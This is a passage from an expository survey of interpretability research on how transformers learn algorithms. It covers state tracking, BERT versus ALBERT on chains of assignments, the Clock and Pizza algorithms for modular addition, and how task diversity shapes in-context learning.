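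The step-by-step solution takes one pass through the network per symbol, while the parallel solution takes a single pass in total. Once a network can write down intermediate results, a limit on its layers therefore applies to each pass, not to the whole calculation.

### Two mechanisms for tracking reorderings

Li and colleagues looked inside language models that had learned to track the order of three or five objects. They generated a million sequences of 100 reorderings and trained each model on 90% of them to give the current order after every reordering. Most experiments used Pythia-160M, a small language model already trained on ordinary text.

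They compared several methods a model might use, each of which would move information through the layers differently. A step-by-step method carries the current order forward by one position per layer. The "associative" method is the pairwise merging described above. After one layer, each position holds the combined effect of the last two reorderings. After two layers it holds the effect of the last four, and after three, the last eight.

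To distinguish these methods, Li and colleagues changed the first reordering in a sequence, which changes the final answer. They then chose a layer and copied its internal vectors from the original run into the altered one, at every position up to a chosen point. If the original answer returned, the copied vectors contained the information the model needed. With each layer, the stretch that has to be restored doubles in length in the associative method and grows by one position in the step-by-step method. Li and colleagues also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the current order from the vectors at each layer.

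Both tests gave evidence of two mechanisms. Some models showed the pattern expected of the associative method. Others first computed whether the final order was an even or odd reordering, then used a version of the associative method for the rest. The first stage is the parity task again, since it only requires checking whether the number of odd reorderings is odd or even. It rules out half of the possible orders, leaving 60 of 120 for five objects. In these models, Li and colleagues found attention heads that focused on the odd reorderings. Restoring vectors from the middle layers also produced answers with the wrong parity, as the proposed mechanism predicts.

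Li and colleagues found no evidence of a step-by-step method. They also found no evidence of a fully parallel method with fixed depth, even for three objects, where such a method exists. As they acknowledge, their tests can rule out some methods but can't confirm every detail of the ones that remain.

Both kinds of model were accurate up to about the length of the training sequences, then quickly got worse on longer ones. Models that used only the associative method usually stayed accurate at longer lengths than the others did. The others still got parity right at lengths where they got the full order wrong. They had also learned parity across the whole sequence before they learned the rest.

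Model size had little effect on which mechanism a model learned. GPT-2 models of various sizes split roughly evenly between the purely associative mechanism and the parity-first one, whether or not they had been trained on text first. Pythia models usually learned the associative mechanism if they had been trained on text and the parity-first mechanism if they started from random weights. Changing only the order of the training examples could change which mechanism a model learned.

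Li and colleagues could also influence which method a model learned. Models first trained to predict parity went on to learn the parity-first method, including pretrained Pythia models that would otherwise have learned the associative one. Random-weight models first trained to predict the next item in artificial documents with recurring topics always learned the associative method. Training first on random items had no such effect. Li and colleagues classified the models in these comparisons by how accuracy changed with sequence length after 10,000 training steps, which is less direct evidence than copying internal vectors.

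### Following a chain of assignments

In the automaton tasks, the symbols arrive in the order in which the machine reads them. Zhang, Backurs and colleagues (2022), in *Unveiling Transformers with LEGO*, introduced a task where the network also has to find the order. LEGO stands for "Learning Equality and Group Operations". A simple problem is

c = −b; a = +1; d = −c; b = −a

and the task is to find the value of every variable. Starting from a, the values are a = 1, b = −1, c = 1 and d = −1. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) treats such a problem as state tracking, because each assignment changes the current value and passes it on.

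The last variable is the only one that appears once, and its value is 1 if the number of minus signs is even and −1 if it is odd. The example has three minus signs, so d is −1. This quick method fails if the problem repeats an assignment or has two separate chains, and it doesn't find the values of the variables in the middle.

Zhang and colleagues found that networks trained from random weights on chains of 12 variables learned the last variable earlier than almost all the others, perhaps by counting minus signs. To see whether this mattered, they trained networks on the first five variables and the last one. These networks did worse on the variables in between than networks trained on the first five alone, even though they were given more information. This is good evidence that learning the last variable early did some harm, but it doesn't establish that the networks counted minus signs.

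Most of the experiments compare BERT with ALBERT, a version of BERT that uses the same weights in every layer. A 12-layer ALBERT applies one layer 12 times, while a 12-layer BERT has 12 different layers. Both learned chains of 12 variables when training covered all of them. When training covered only the first six, BERT did slightly better than chance on the seventh variable and no better than chance after that. ALBERT was almost perfect on the seventh and eighth and above chance on the ninth.

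ALBERT also solved the seventh variable as soon as it had learned the first six, whereas BERT's accuracy on it rose slowly after training was otherwise complete. One would expect this if ALBERT had learned an operation that moves along the chain and could repeat it. Probes supported this idea, since variables further along the chain became readable at later layers, and the relation was more linear in ALBERT than in BERT.

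### BERT and ALBERT on chains of four

Redman, Johnson and Robinson (2026), in *Shortcut Solutions Learned by Transformers Impair Continual Compositional Reasoning*, compared the two designs at different sizes. They built their problems from the six positions of a triangle, but each set of problems used only two positions and an operation that either switched between them or did nothing. They trained the networks on three of these problem sets in turn, using chains of four variables and making 100 passes through each set, then tested them on chains of up to six. They used four sets of starting weights for each design.

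A two-layer BERT could learn chains of four variables if it had enough attention heads. Adding layers did not reliably extend this to longer chains, and BERT models of most sizes scored near chance (50%) on the fifth variable. With 12 layers, BERT sometimes failed even on the fourth. One of the four large BERT networks learned the first set of problems but never learned the later ones.

ALBERT needed at least four layers to learn chains of four, while BERT needed two. With six or more, ALBERT was also nearly perfect on the fifth variable. With at least four layers, it almost always learned the second set of problems faster than the first. BERT showed no clear relation between size and this kind of transfer.

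To look for a reason, Redman and colleagues examined small networks with six layers and one attention head per layer. In ALBERT, each assignment mostly attended to the one before it in the chain, as in a step-by-step procedure. In BERT's later layers, all the outputs attended to the same token in the first assignment. Redman and colleagues interpret this as a shortcut, but they didn't test whether changing the attention changed the answers, and they say that causal tests are still needed.

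After training on a new set of problems, both designs fell to almost zero accuracy on the old ones. Mixing in 1% of the old examples prevented most of this loss.

A harder test required the networks to combine separate sets of problems. The sets now had one position in common, and the test chains moved between positions from different sets. The small ALBERT got about 35% of the fifth variables right, slightly above chance, and nearly 60% when training included old examples. It reached 85% when it trained on mixed chains from the start. BERT failed similarly. Gradually adding mixed chains to the training brought ALBERT, but not BERT, close to its best score. Since the last stage of that training used the full range of mixed chains, ALBERT's recovery doesn't show that it could combine operations it had only seen separately.

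The networks are small, the problems are short and artificial, and the test for longer chains goes only two steps beyond training. Zhang and colleagues had found that all six positions of the triangle were much harder, and no network did well on more than one extra variable.

### Adding new layers and repeating one

A new layer has its own weights, so it can learn a different operation from the layers before it. This may be why BERT could learn chains of four in two layers. But if the training problems never need a fifth step, no layer is trained to do one. A network that repeats the same layer can reuse the weights that work on the second step for the fifth, as long as enough repetitions remain. Such a network can therefore need more passes for a short chain and still do better on a longer one.

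In its simplest form, each repetition would handle one assignment, like a loop in a computer program. ALBERT needed four layers for chains of four, which fits this account, but some results on longer chains do not. Zhang and colleagues found that the depth needed for chains of 12 seemed to grow more slowly than the length of the chain. Some of their 12-layer networks also did well on chains of 20 after training on the first 14 variables. Twelve layers handling one assignment each would not be enough for a chain of 20, so the networks may have combined several steps at once.

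ALBERT's advantage might also come from having far fewer parameters than BERT. Zhang and colleagues tested a "thin" BERT with about as many parameters as ALBERT, made by reducing its width from 768 to 96. It did not learn even the training task, and its accuracy on the third variable was still near 50% after 200 passes through the data. Redman and colleagues take this as evidence that the smaller parameter count does not explain ALBERT's advantage. This is weak evidence, because such a narrow network may fail for reasons unrelated to shared weights. Their own comparison is more useful. They made smaller BERTs by removing layers or attention heads, and none extended to longer chains as well as the full ALBERT did.

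Pretraining, like repeating a layer, improved results on longer chains. A BERT already trained on ordinary text did much better than one with random starting weights. Zhang and colleagues traced much of this advantage to two kinds of attention head, one that links repeated occurrences of the same variable and one that passes information between neighbouring tokens. When they trained a random-weight BERT to imitate these two attention patterns on random input, it gained a similar advantage on LEGO.

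Repetition also needs suitable training. ALBERT did better on longer chains when the number of repetitions varied between 6 and 12 during training and was fixed at 12 for the test. If each pass extends the chain by a step, a network that finishes early should leave its answer unchanged on the remaining passes, and varying the number of passes during training encourages this. The looped network for graph connectivity was not trained this way, and its answers deteriorated after too many repetitions.

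### Depth and hierarchical grammar

An earlier experiment found that more layers helped with English grammar only up to a point. To turn "The dog that can swim will bark" into a question, a speaker moves "will" to the front because it belongs to the main clause. Moving the first auxiliary verb would give "Can the dog that swim will bark?" On simpler sentences such as "The dog will bark", both rules give the right answer. Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, trained networks on sentences that fit both rules and tested them on sentences that require the hierarchical rule of moving the main clause's auxiliary. In a second task, the networks had to choose the right form of a verb, which depends on its subject, not the nearest noun.

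They trained transformers with 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 layers, ten times each, for 300,000 steps. On both tasks, networks of intermediate depth were the most likely to reach 80% on the new sentences. The shallowest and deepest networks rarely or never did. The networks that succeeded did so long after they had mastered sentences like the training ones, which resembled grokking.

This delay also explains why earlier studies concluded that transformers could not learn the hierarchical rule. Those studies stopped training when accuracy on familiar kinds of sentence stopped improving. At that point, Murty and colleagues' networks of the best depth averaged under 40% on the new questions and under 50% on the new verb forms. By the end of training, these averages had risen to somewhat under 90% and 80%, respectively. Some earlier studies also used networks with only one to three layers, or with 12.

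Murty and colleagues then measured how closely each network's internal computation resembled a tree that builds phrases from smaller phrases. Networks of the best depth scored highest, whereas weight size and attention sharpness did not identify that depth. The comparison covered only three depths per task, and even the networks that failed had learned trees close to the correct grammar.

The experiment does not isolate the effect of depth. All the networks had a width of 512, so the deeper ones also had more parameters, and they may have needed a different learning rate or more training. Murty and colleagues also did not vary the amount of training data. Their result is therefore evidence about which networks learned the rule within a fixed training run, and the best depth could change with a longer run or a different dataset.

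## Width, attention and two algorithms for modular addition

Tests on longer chains of assignments showed that BERT and ALBERT had learned different solutions. No such test exists for modular addition, which is addition on a clock with a fixed number of hours, because an experimenter can already check every pair of numbers. Two networks can get every pair right while computing the answers differently. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, described two algorithms that small transformers learn for this task and found that attention and width influence which one a network learns.

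### Numbers as points on a circle

Both algorithms place the hours on a circle. On a clock with p hours, the number a becomes the point

E<sub>a</sub> = (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/p

and the whole number k, the frequency, is how many times the numbers go round the circle before they return to the start. An ordinary clock has p = 12 and k = 1, so each hour is 30 degrees further round. With k = 5, each hour is 150 degrees further round, which gives the same twelve points in a different order.

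Researchers had already seen such circles in networks trained on modular addition. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, then worked out how a transformer uses them to add. They trained a one-layer transformer of width 128 to add on a 113-hour clock, using 30% of the pairs. The vectors it learned for the numbers consisted almost entirely of waves with six frequencies, and the later parts of the network used five of them. Removing those five reduced accuracy to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved performance. Researchers call these mechanisms Fourier circuits because splitting a pattern into waves is called Fourier analysis. Varma and colleagues looked for the same mechanism when they compared networks that used the rule with networks that had memorised.

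### The Clock algorithm

To add 9 and 5 on a 12-hour clock, we can add their angles. Nine o'clock is at 270 degrees and five o'clock is at 150, so the sum is 420 degrees. Subtracting a full turn leaves 60 degrees, which is two o'clock.

A network has only the coordinates of the two points, but it can add the angles by multiplying sines and cosines:

cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb

sin w(a + b) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb

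The point for 9 is (0, −1) and the point for 5 is (−0.87, 0.5). The first formula gives 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 and the second gives 0.87 + 0 = 0.87, and (0.5, 0.87) is the point for 2. The network then compares this point with the point for every possible answer c, which gives c the score

cos w(a + b − c)

The score is 1 for two o'clock, 0.87 for one and three o'clock, and −1 for eight o'clock.

With 113 hours and a frequency of 1, the correct answer would score only 0.0015 higher than its neighbours. Adding waves of several frequencies widens this gap, because they all peak at the correct answer and partly cancel elsewhere. In Nanda and colleagues' network, a weighted sum of five such waves accounted for 95% of the variation in the scores.

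Each term in the two formulas is a coordinate of one number times a coordinate of the other. Attention can help compute these products because its weights depend on the tokens and multiply the vectors it moves between positions.

### The Pizza algorithm

If the attention weights are constant, attention can only add or average the two vectors. The average is

(E<sub>a</sub> + E<sub>b</sub>) / 2 = cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

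The average for 9 and 5 is (−0.43, −0.25), a point inside the circle in the direction of seven o'clock, halfway between the two hours. Doubling that angle gives fourteen o'clock, which is two o'clock. Zhong and colleagues call this the Pizza algorithm because the averages of pairs with the same answer lie on a line through the centre, inside a pair of opposite slices.

The average of two numbers' positions on the clock sometimes points in the opposite direction from half their sum. For 11 and 1, it points to 12, although half their sum is 6, because the first factor in the formula is negative. Doubling the angle removes this ambiguity, since 6 + 6 and 12 + 12 are both 0 on the clock.

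The feed-forward layer can double an angle approximately by using absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. If the average has coordinates x and y, the layer needs to compute

u = |x| − |y| and v = (|x + y| − |x − y|) / √2

Two ReLU units, one for each sign of the input, produce an absolute value. For 9 + 5, u is about 0.18 and v about 0.35. Comparing (u, v) with the points for the possible answers gives a score of 0.40 for two o'clock, 0.35 for three o'clock and 0.34 for one o'clock, so the network answers 2.

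In general, the Pizza score for c is approximately

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos w(a + b − c)

The feed-forward layer removes the sign of the first factor but not its size, so the scores are weaker when the two numbers are far apart on the circle and vanish when they are exactly opposite. For example, 9 and 3 average to the centre of the clock, and so do 8 and 2, although the answers are 0 and 10.

Zhong and colleagues' networks avoided this problem by using several circles, since two numbers that are opposite at one frequency are usually not opposite at another. The researchers trained the networks on addition modulo 59 and then restricted the number vectors to selected circles. A Pizza network got 32.8% of the sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three. It had also learned three circles at twice the frequencies of the first three, on which nearly opposite numbers are close together, and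 it got every sum right with all six. A Clock network needed only three circles to get every sum right.

Trained networks use many more units than the four absolute values require. In a related network without attention, Zhong and colleagues found 44 units working on a single circle. They showed that the combined output was close to a wave with the doubled angle, but did not explain why those units produce such a wave. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) addresses that question by describing the feed-forward layer as carrying out numerical integration.

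### Gradient symmetricity and distance irrelevance

Zhong and colleagues used two measurements to classify large numbers of networks. One of them, gradient symmetricity, takes the direction of change in each of the two input vectors that raises the score of a possible answer fastest. It is the cosine of the angle between these two directions, averaged over 100 random combinations of inputs and answer. In an ideal Pizza network, the score depends only on the average of the input vectors, so the two directions are the same and the value is 1. In a Clock network, the effect of changing one input vector depends on the other, so the directions generally differ.

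Distance irrelevance is a ratio of two standard deviations of the correct answers' scores:

q = (average spread among pairs with the same a − b) / (spread among all pairs)

An ideal Pizza network has a value of 0 because the score of its correct answer depends only on the difference between the inputs. An ideal Clock network would give every correct answer the same score, so there would be no variation to measure, but trained Clock networks have some variation that does not depend on the difference. Pizza networks typically have values up to 0.4, and Clock networks typically have higher ones.

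| Network | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance |
|---|---|---|
| Constant attention (Pizza) | 99.4% | 0.17 |
| Ordinary attention (Clock) | 33.4% | 0.85 |

When the measurements disagree, Zhong and colleagues use low distance irrelevance to identify Pizza and high gradient symmetricity to rule out Clock. They also compared the formulas directly with the scores of the constant-attention network, one circle at a time. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation and the Clock formula about 75%.

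### How attention and width move the boundary

To find out what determines the algorithm, Zhong and colleagues varied how much of the attention mechanism a network could use. They replaced the attention weights M with

M′ = αM + (1 − α)J

where J is a table filled with 1s and α is the "attention rate". At a rate of 0 attention is constant, and at 1 it is ordinary attention. They trained on 80% of the 3,481 pairs for 20,000 epochs and discarded the minority of networks that did not get every remaining pair right.

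In one-layer networks of width 128, low attention rates led to Pizza and high rates to Clock, with a fairly sharp transition between them. When the width also varied, from 32 to 512, the boundary was close to a straight line, and wider networks needed a higher attention rate to learn Clock. Extrapolating this line suggested that a wide enough network could learn Pizza even with ordinary attention, so Zhong and colleagues trained networks of width 1,024. After several attempts, they found one that met their definition of Pizza, with a gradient symmetricity of 99.5% and a distance irrelevance of 0.156. Pizza therefore doesn't require artificially weakened attention, but this result doesn't show how often wide transformers learn it.

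Their explanation is that extra width benefits the linear layers more than attention. The vectors get more dimensions and the feed-forward layer gets more units, but each attention head still assigns a single number to each pair of positions, and the networks had four heads at every width. This is plausible but untested. The main experiments also used the same learning rate and weight decay throughout, which may suit some widths better than others. Training length could also matter, because a network with ordinary attention showed a Pizza-like pattern early on that later faded.

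### Mixed algorithms and networks without circles

Networks near the boundary had intermediate measurements. Zhong and colleagues suggest that such a network could use the Clock algorithm on some of its circles and the Pizza algorithm on others, and add the resulting scores.

Only 34% of the successful one-layer transformers passed the test for circularity, and the diagrams of the boundary show only those networks. Circles were rarer in deeper networks, at 10% with two layers, 12% with three and 6% with four. Some of the networks that failed the test had arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve instead of a circle, and Zhong and colleagues did not work out how these networks add.

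However, the test required the four largest components of the number vectors to match single waves almost perfectly, so a network that mixed two frequencies in one component could fail it while still using Fourier features. The low percentages therefore don't show that most networks use an unknown algorithm. But the effect of width on whether a network uses Clock or Pizza is known only for a minority of the trained networks.

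### Whether networks converge on one solution

Researchers who study mechanisms inside networks hope that what they learn from one network will apply to others. Universality is the idea that networks trained on similar tasks develop similar features and circuits. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) distinguish a strong version, in which networks develop the same features and circuits, from a weak version, in which they share general principles but implement them in somewhat arbitrary ways.

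They extended the Clock algorithm to other operations, such as reordering five objects. In their account, the network turns each input into a matrix, multiplies the two matrices, and compares the product with the matrix for each possible answer. For hours on a clock, the matrices are rotations, and multiplying two rotations adds their angles. A task has several possible sets of matrices, called representations. In clock arithmetic, each frequency corresponds to one representation.

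Chughtai and colleagues trained transformers and simpler feed-forward networks on seven such tasks, with four sets of starting weights for each. All the networks fitted the account, but which representations they used, and how many, varied even between networks that differed only in their starting weights. The transformers had more parameters than the feed-forward networks but learned fewer representations. Chughtai and colleagues conclude that the results support weak universality and count against the strong version. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains how particular frequencies emerge through a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which random starting weights give some frequencies an advantage.

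The discovery of Pizza was a further problem for universality, because it suggested that networks could differ in their computation as well as their frequencies. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue that Clock and Pizza are two ways of carrying out one abstract algorithm.

Their idea is easiest to see on the 12-hour clock. A wave with frequency 3 repeats every four hours, so it can only narrow the answer to 9 + 5 down to 2, 6 or 10. A wave with frequency 4 repeats every three hours and narrows it down to 2, 5, 8 or 11. Only 2 is in both sets. The Chinese Remainder Theorem guarantees that this works because 3 and 4 have no common factor and their product is 12.

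A clock with 59 hours has no such factors, but its waves still group the hours approximately. At a frequency of 17, numbers that differ by 7 are neighbours on the circle, so a unit that responds strongly to 20 also responds to 13 and 27, and somewhat less to 6 and 34. McCracken and colleagues call such a group an approximate coset, and the method the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. Each frequency picks out a different group, and the correct answer is the number that belongs to all of them.

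McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of random frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of hours on the clock. By their formula, four frequencies are enough on a 59-hour clock to give at least an even chance that the correct answer's score leads every other by more than a tenth of the maximum score. Twelve are enough for a million hours. The number of frequencies in trained networks also grew logarithmically. When they replaced the first-layer units with simple waves, networks of both kinds kept their full accuracy across a wide range of training settings. The waves fit the units better in wider networks, where fewer units mixed two frequencies.

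Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that trained networks with ordinary and constant attention use the same algorithm at a more detailed level too. In their model, the input to each first-layer unit has the form

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ)

where φ and ψ shift the two waves. If the shifts are equal, this becomes

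(cos wa + cos wb) cos φ − (sin wa + sin wb) sin φ

which depends only on the sum of the two number vectors, as in Pizza. The inputs to all units with the same frequency then form a disc. If the shifts are unrelated, they form a torus, the shape of a ring doughnut. Neither case gives the circle that Clock would produce before the feed-forward layer.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues tested this on hundreds of trained networks. With both kinds of attention, most units responded most strongly to pairs of nearly equal numbers, as expected from the disc. They also examined one frequency in each of two networks published by Zhong and colleagues, one labelled Clock and the other Pizza. Two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variation at those frequencies, and both networks had the disc. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock circuit is possible in theory but does not occur naturally.

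### When two circuits are the same algorithm

Part of this dispute is about how similar networks must be internally, beyond giving the same answers, to count as using the same algorithm. Each group requires a different degree of similarity.

| What two networks must share | Clock and Pizza | Two Clock networks with different frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer for every pair | Same | Same |
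| Waves that each narrow down the answer, with scores added together (McCracken and colleagues) | Same | Same |
| The dependence of the scores on the two inputs (Zhong and colleagues) | Different | Same |
| The frequencies themselves (strong universality in Chughtai and colleagues) | Usually different | Different |

McCracken and colleagues compare Clock and Pizza to two programs that search a graph in the same order but store their lists differently. This abstract description covers networks with different designs and predicts how many frequencies they need, but its definition of an approximate coset is very broad. McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that any unit that computes a wave satisfies their theorem about approximate cosets. The evidence for the theory is therefore the finding that the units do compute waves, together with the number of frequencies, and neither distinguishes multiplying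 the inputs from averaging them.

Zhong and colleagues' standard is narrower and more useful for predicting errors. When only one circle is left, Pizza fails on pairs of numbers that are nearly opposite each other on the circle, while Clock's accuracy doesn't depend on the difference between the numbers. But they also define Pizza by the pattern of its scores rather than by a particular circuit, because they prove that any symmetric linear combination of the two inputs' sines and cosines contains the factor cos(w(a − b)/2). Several different circuits could therefore count as Pizza.

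The evidence that natural Clock networks do not exist is mixed. The disc in the published Clock network supports the claim, because it is hard to reconcile with an attention layer that has already added the angles. But a part of the signal that explains less than 1% of the variation could still affect the scores, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues themselves found a few units in networks with ordinary attention that had a component depending on the sum of the inputs. The replacement experiment shows that simple waves are enough for correct answers, but it does not rule out that the discarded remainder affected the scores.

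Their own results also show a difference in gradient symmetricity between networks with ordinary attention and networks with constant attention. They calculated it for all 205,379 combinations of inputs and answer in each network, and compared the two groups with a statistic that is zero when two distributions are identical. The statistic was 0.78 for gradient symmetricity and 0.21 for distance irrelevance, but at most 0.03 for the pairs to which units responded most strongly. Some networks with ordinary attention were indistinguishable from ones with constant attention on either of Zhong and colleagues' measurements. Attention still changed how the scores depended on the inputs, though that change may or may not amount to a different algorithm.

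## Varied training data and rules inferred from the prompt

A network that adds hours on a clock applies the same rule to every problem, so training can build that rule into its weights. In other tasks the rule changes from one prompt to the next, and the network has to infer it from examples in the prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. The weights stay fixed while the network answers, so what it can infer depends on its training. If the training prompts are too alike, it may learn a shortcut or a list of familiar rules instead of a general method. How much variety the network needs to learn the general method seems to depend on its size.

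### Completing ABA and ABB patterns

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, used a task with two rules, ABA and ABB. Each prompt gives three example words that follow one of the rules, then two new words, and the network has to add a third word that follows the same rule. The answer is "sun" after "cat dog cat sun tree" (ABA) and "tree" after "cat dog dog sun tree" (ABB). Li and Webb drew four different words at random for every prompt, so the network can't infer the rule from any single word.

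Most of Li and Webb's networks used the architecture of the smallest GPT-2, with 12 layers and about 86 million parameters. In one trained network, they found three attention heads in the first layer that linked the third word to the earlier word it repeated. These heads produced similar output for all prompts with the same rule, whatever the words. When Li and Webb copied this output from an ABA prompt into an ABB prompt with the same third word, the network's answer shifted towards the ABA rule. Later layers used the rule to select one of the two new words.

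To look for such a mechanism in many networks, they averaged the internal vector at the third word over 1,000 ABA prompts and over 1,000 ABB prompts. They then took a new ABA prompt, subtracted the ABA average at that position in every layer, and added the ABB average:

z ← z − e<sub>ABA</sub> + e<sub>ABB</sub>

For ABB prompts they did the reverse. The words in the prompt stay the same, so if the answer changes to the one the other rule would give, the network must be using a representation of the rule that works across different words. The flip rate is the share of test prompts where the answer changes this way.

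A high flip rate is good causal evidence, but a low one is harder to interpret. For example, the swap would fail if the network followed the rule but compared the words at the end of the prompt instead of at the third word.

### How variety changes the flip rate

Li and Webb varied the training data in four ways, one of which was to make some words appear only as A and others only as B. If every word has a fixed role, the network can identify the rule from the third word alone, without comparing it with the others.

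| What varied | Less variety | More variety |
|---|---|---|
| Number of words in the vocabulary | 0% with 50 words, 5% with 100 | close to 100% with 500 or more |
| Number of rules (100 words) | 5% with 2 rules | 95% with 10 rules |
| Share of words tied to one role | near 0% with all words | 98% with none |
| Number of training prompts (10,000 words) | near 0% with 200 | 100% with 100,000 or more |

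The last row shows little about whether networks learn a shortcut or a rule, because the networks trained on very few prompts had memorised them and could not solve new ones. The comparison of two rules with ten is also flawed, because the length of the example changed along with the number of rules. The two rules were the three-word patterns, while the ten were five-word patterns such as ABCBA.

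The role experiment is more informative because all its networks solved new prompts of the familiar kind. Li and Webb then tested the networks on prompts with the roles reversed, so that words that had appeared only as A in training now appeared as B. With a vocabulary of 100 words, accuracy on the reversed prompts fell as Li and Webb tied more words to roles in training, which shows that the networks had learned a shortcut. They also measured this experiment's flip rates on reversed prompts, so the accuracy and flip-rate results are not independent.

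With 10,000 words, the networks solved the reversed prompts perfectly even when every word had a fixed role in training. This is probably because learning thousands of separate roles takes longer than learning to compare words. Lack of storage can't explain it, since the roles take one bit per word, or 10,000 bits in total, and the network had about 94 million parameters.

These results did not require attention. A plain feed-forward network with about 17 million parameters also reached a flip rate of 100% with 10,000 words, and its flip rate fell in the same way when more words had fixed roles.

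Li and Webb measured the flip rates for vocabulary size when a network first reached 95% accuracy. At 50 and 100 words, the flip rate rose sharply much later in training. This late rise probably also explains why the network with 100 words and no fixed roles scored 98% in one experiment and 5% in another. Li and Webb compare the rise to grokking, although these networks could already solve unseen prompts. They used no weight decay, so the account of grokking by Varma and colleagues, in which weight decay removes the less efficient solution, doesn't directly explain the rise.

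They describe the earlier solution as statistical but don't identify what it computes. It could be a table of examples. With 50 words there are only 4,900 possible three-word examples, and two million training prompts would contain each one about 400 times. A network that had learned the rule for each example separately would solve nearly any new prompt. With 500 words there are 499,000 possible examples, and each would appear about four times.

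### A small and a large network with 50 words

Li and Webb also trained a smaller network on the 50-word task. It had two layers, two attention heads per layer, a width of 128 and 0.53 million parameters. The large network had 12 layers, 12 heads per layer, a width of 768 and 85.9 million parameters.

The large network reached 95% accuracy in far fewer steps than the small one, but its flip rate was 0% at that point and didn't rise until it had trained for about 6.5 times as many steps. The small network's flip rate was already 96.2% when it reached 95% accuracy, so it seems to have skipped the statistical phase and learned the rule directly.

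Li and Webb suggest that the small network lacked the capacity for the statistical solution. This resembles the argument that a network too small to memorise has to find a rule, but the large network was not memorising prompts, since it solved new ones. If the large network had learned a table of 4,900 examples, the small network had room for the same table. At one bit per example, the table would take 4,900 bits, and the small network could hold more than 400,000 even at the 0.785 bits per parameter that Song and Ye measured. The small network may instead have learned such a table too slowly, as Song and Ye's smaller networks did with the answers to division problems.

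Results from two network sizes and one vocabulary aren't enough to decide between these explanations. The networks differed in depth, width and number of heads, so any of these could have caused the difference. They had the same learning rate, which may have suited one better than the other, and the small network had trained for longer when Li and Webb measured its flip rate. Without results for sizes in between, it is also unclear whether the statistical phase appears gradually or abruptly as networks grow.

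### In-context regression

Another task makes it possible to calculate in advance what a network should answer if it has learned only the training rules, and what it should answer if it has learned a general method. Suppose a shop sells eight goods at unknown prices. The prompt lists several baskets with their totals, each slightly wrong, and the network has to predict the total for another basket. In mathematical terms this is linear regression, where a hidden vector **w** (the price list) turns each input **x** (the basket) into an output y:

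y = **w** · **x** + noise

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023), Raventós, Paul and colleagues trained transformers on prompts from a fixed number of price lists. They call this number, M, the task diversity. The baskets were new every time, but the price lists recurred. They then tested the networks on new price lists.

One way to solve the training prompts is to store all M price lists and check how well each one fits the totals in the prompt. The best estimate is then a weighted average of the stored lists:

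**ŵ** = Σ<sub>i</sub> e<sup>−E<sub>i</sub>/2σ²</sup> **w**<sub>i</sub> / Σ<sub>i</sub> e<sup>−E<sub>i</sub>/2σ²</sup>

where E<sub>i</sub> is the sum of the squared errors that list i makes on the baskets so far, and σ² is the variance of the noise. No method has a lower expected error on the training lists, but this one does badly on a price list that is far from all the stored ones.

The general method is ridge regression, which calculates the prices from the prompt alone:

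**ŵ** = (X<sup>T</sup>X + σ²I)<sup>−1</sup> X<sup>T</sup>**y**

Here X contains the baskets and **y** contains their totals. This method makes somewhat larger errors than the stored lists on the training tasks, but it is the best method for new tasks.

With up to about 64 price lists, an eight-layer transformer of width 128 performed like the stored-list method, doing well on the training lists and poorly on new ones. With more lists, it moved towards ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues located a threshold by training the network on more prompts without adding price lists. Below about 2<sup>14</sup> lists (16,384), the extra training made the network more like the stored-list method. Above 2<sup>15</sup> (32,768), it made the network more like ridge regression, even though the stored-list method would have given a lower training loss.

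### Larger networks need more varied tasks

The threshold was lower in a smaller network with four layers and a width of 64. It lay between 2<sup>11</sup> and 2<sup>12</sup> price lists, about an eighth of the larger network's threshold. Making this small network wider or deeper raised its threshold, so the enlarged versions needed more varied training before they learned the general method. Widening the eight-layer network did not raise its threshold. Stronger weight decay lowered the threshold but also made the predictions worse.

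*The Effect of Model Capacity on the Emergence of In-Context Learning*, by Ottlik, Ri and colleagues, reports the same kind of shift when network capacity varies. When they restricted capacity enough, transformers moved from the best estimator for the training tasks to one that suits new tasks. They attribute this to the restricted networks being unable to memorise all the training tasks.

A rough count suggests that storage capacity alone doesn't set the threshold in the experiments by Raventós and colleagues. The eight-layer network has about 1.6 million parameters in its layers, and 16,384 lists of eight prices contain about 131,000 numbers, so there are about 12 parameters for each price. The small network has about the same number per price at the lower end of its threshold range. At two to four bits per parameter, either network could store every price fairly precisely, though it also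 needs parameters to compare the lists with the prompt.

Raventós and colleagues also tested whether the transformer was only storing the price lists imprecisely. They replaced each stored list with a cloud of similar lists and chose the cloud size that worked best on new tasks. The transformer still did better than this blurred version, so it had learned more than imprecise copies of the lists.

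*Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (2024) challenges the capacity explanation more directly, using a one-layer transformer that classifies items from examples in the prompt. The parts of the network that memorise are largely independent of the parts that generalise, and the paper attributes the transition to how fast each part learns. Song and Ye's timing experiments on division support a similar view. Neither study used regression, where limited capacity may still matter.

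When the training data contain no fixed list of problems to learn, extra size seems to help. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022) used a new regression problem for every training prompt. Larger networks were more accurate on most kinds of unfamiliar prompt, though not when the experimenters rescaled the inputs. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (Goddard, Smith and colleagues, 2025) found a transition from specialised to general solutions using a different measure of task diversity, so the transition doesn't depend only on the number of tasks.

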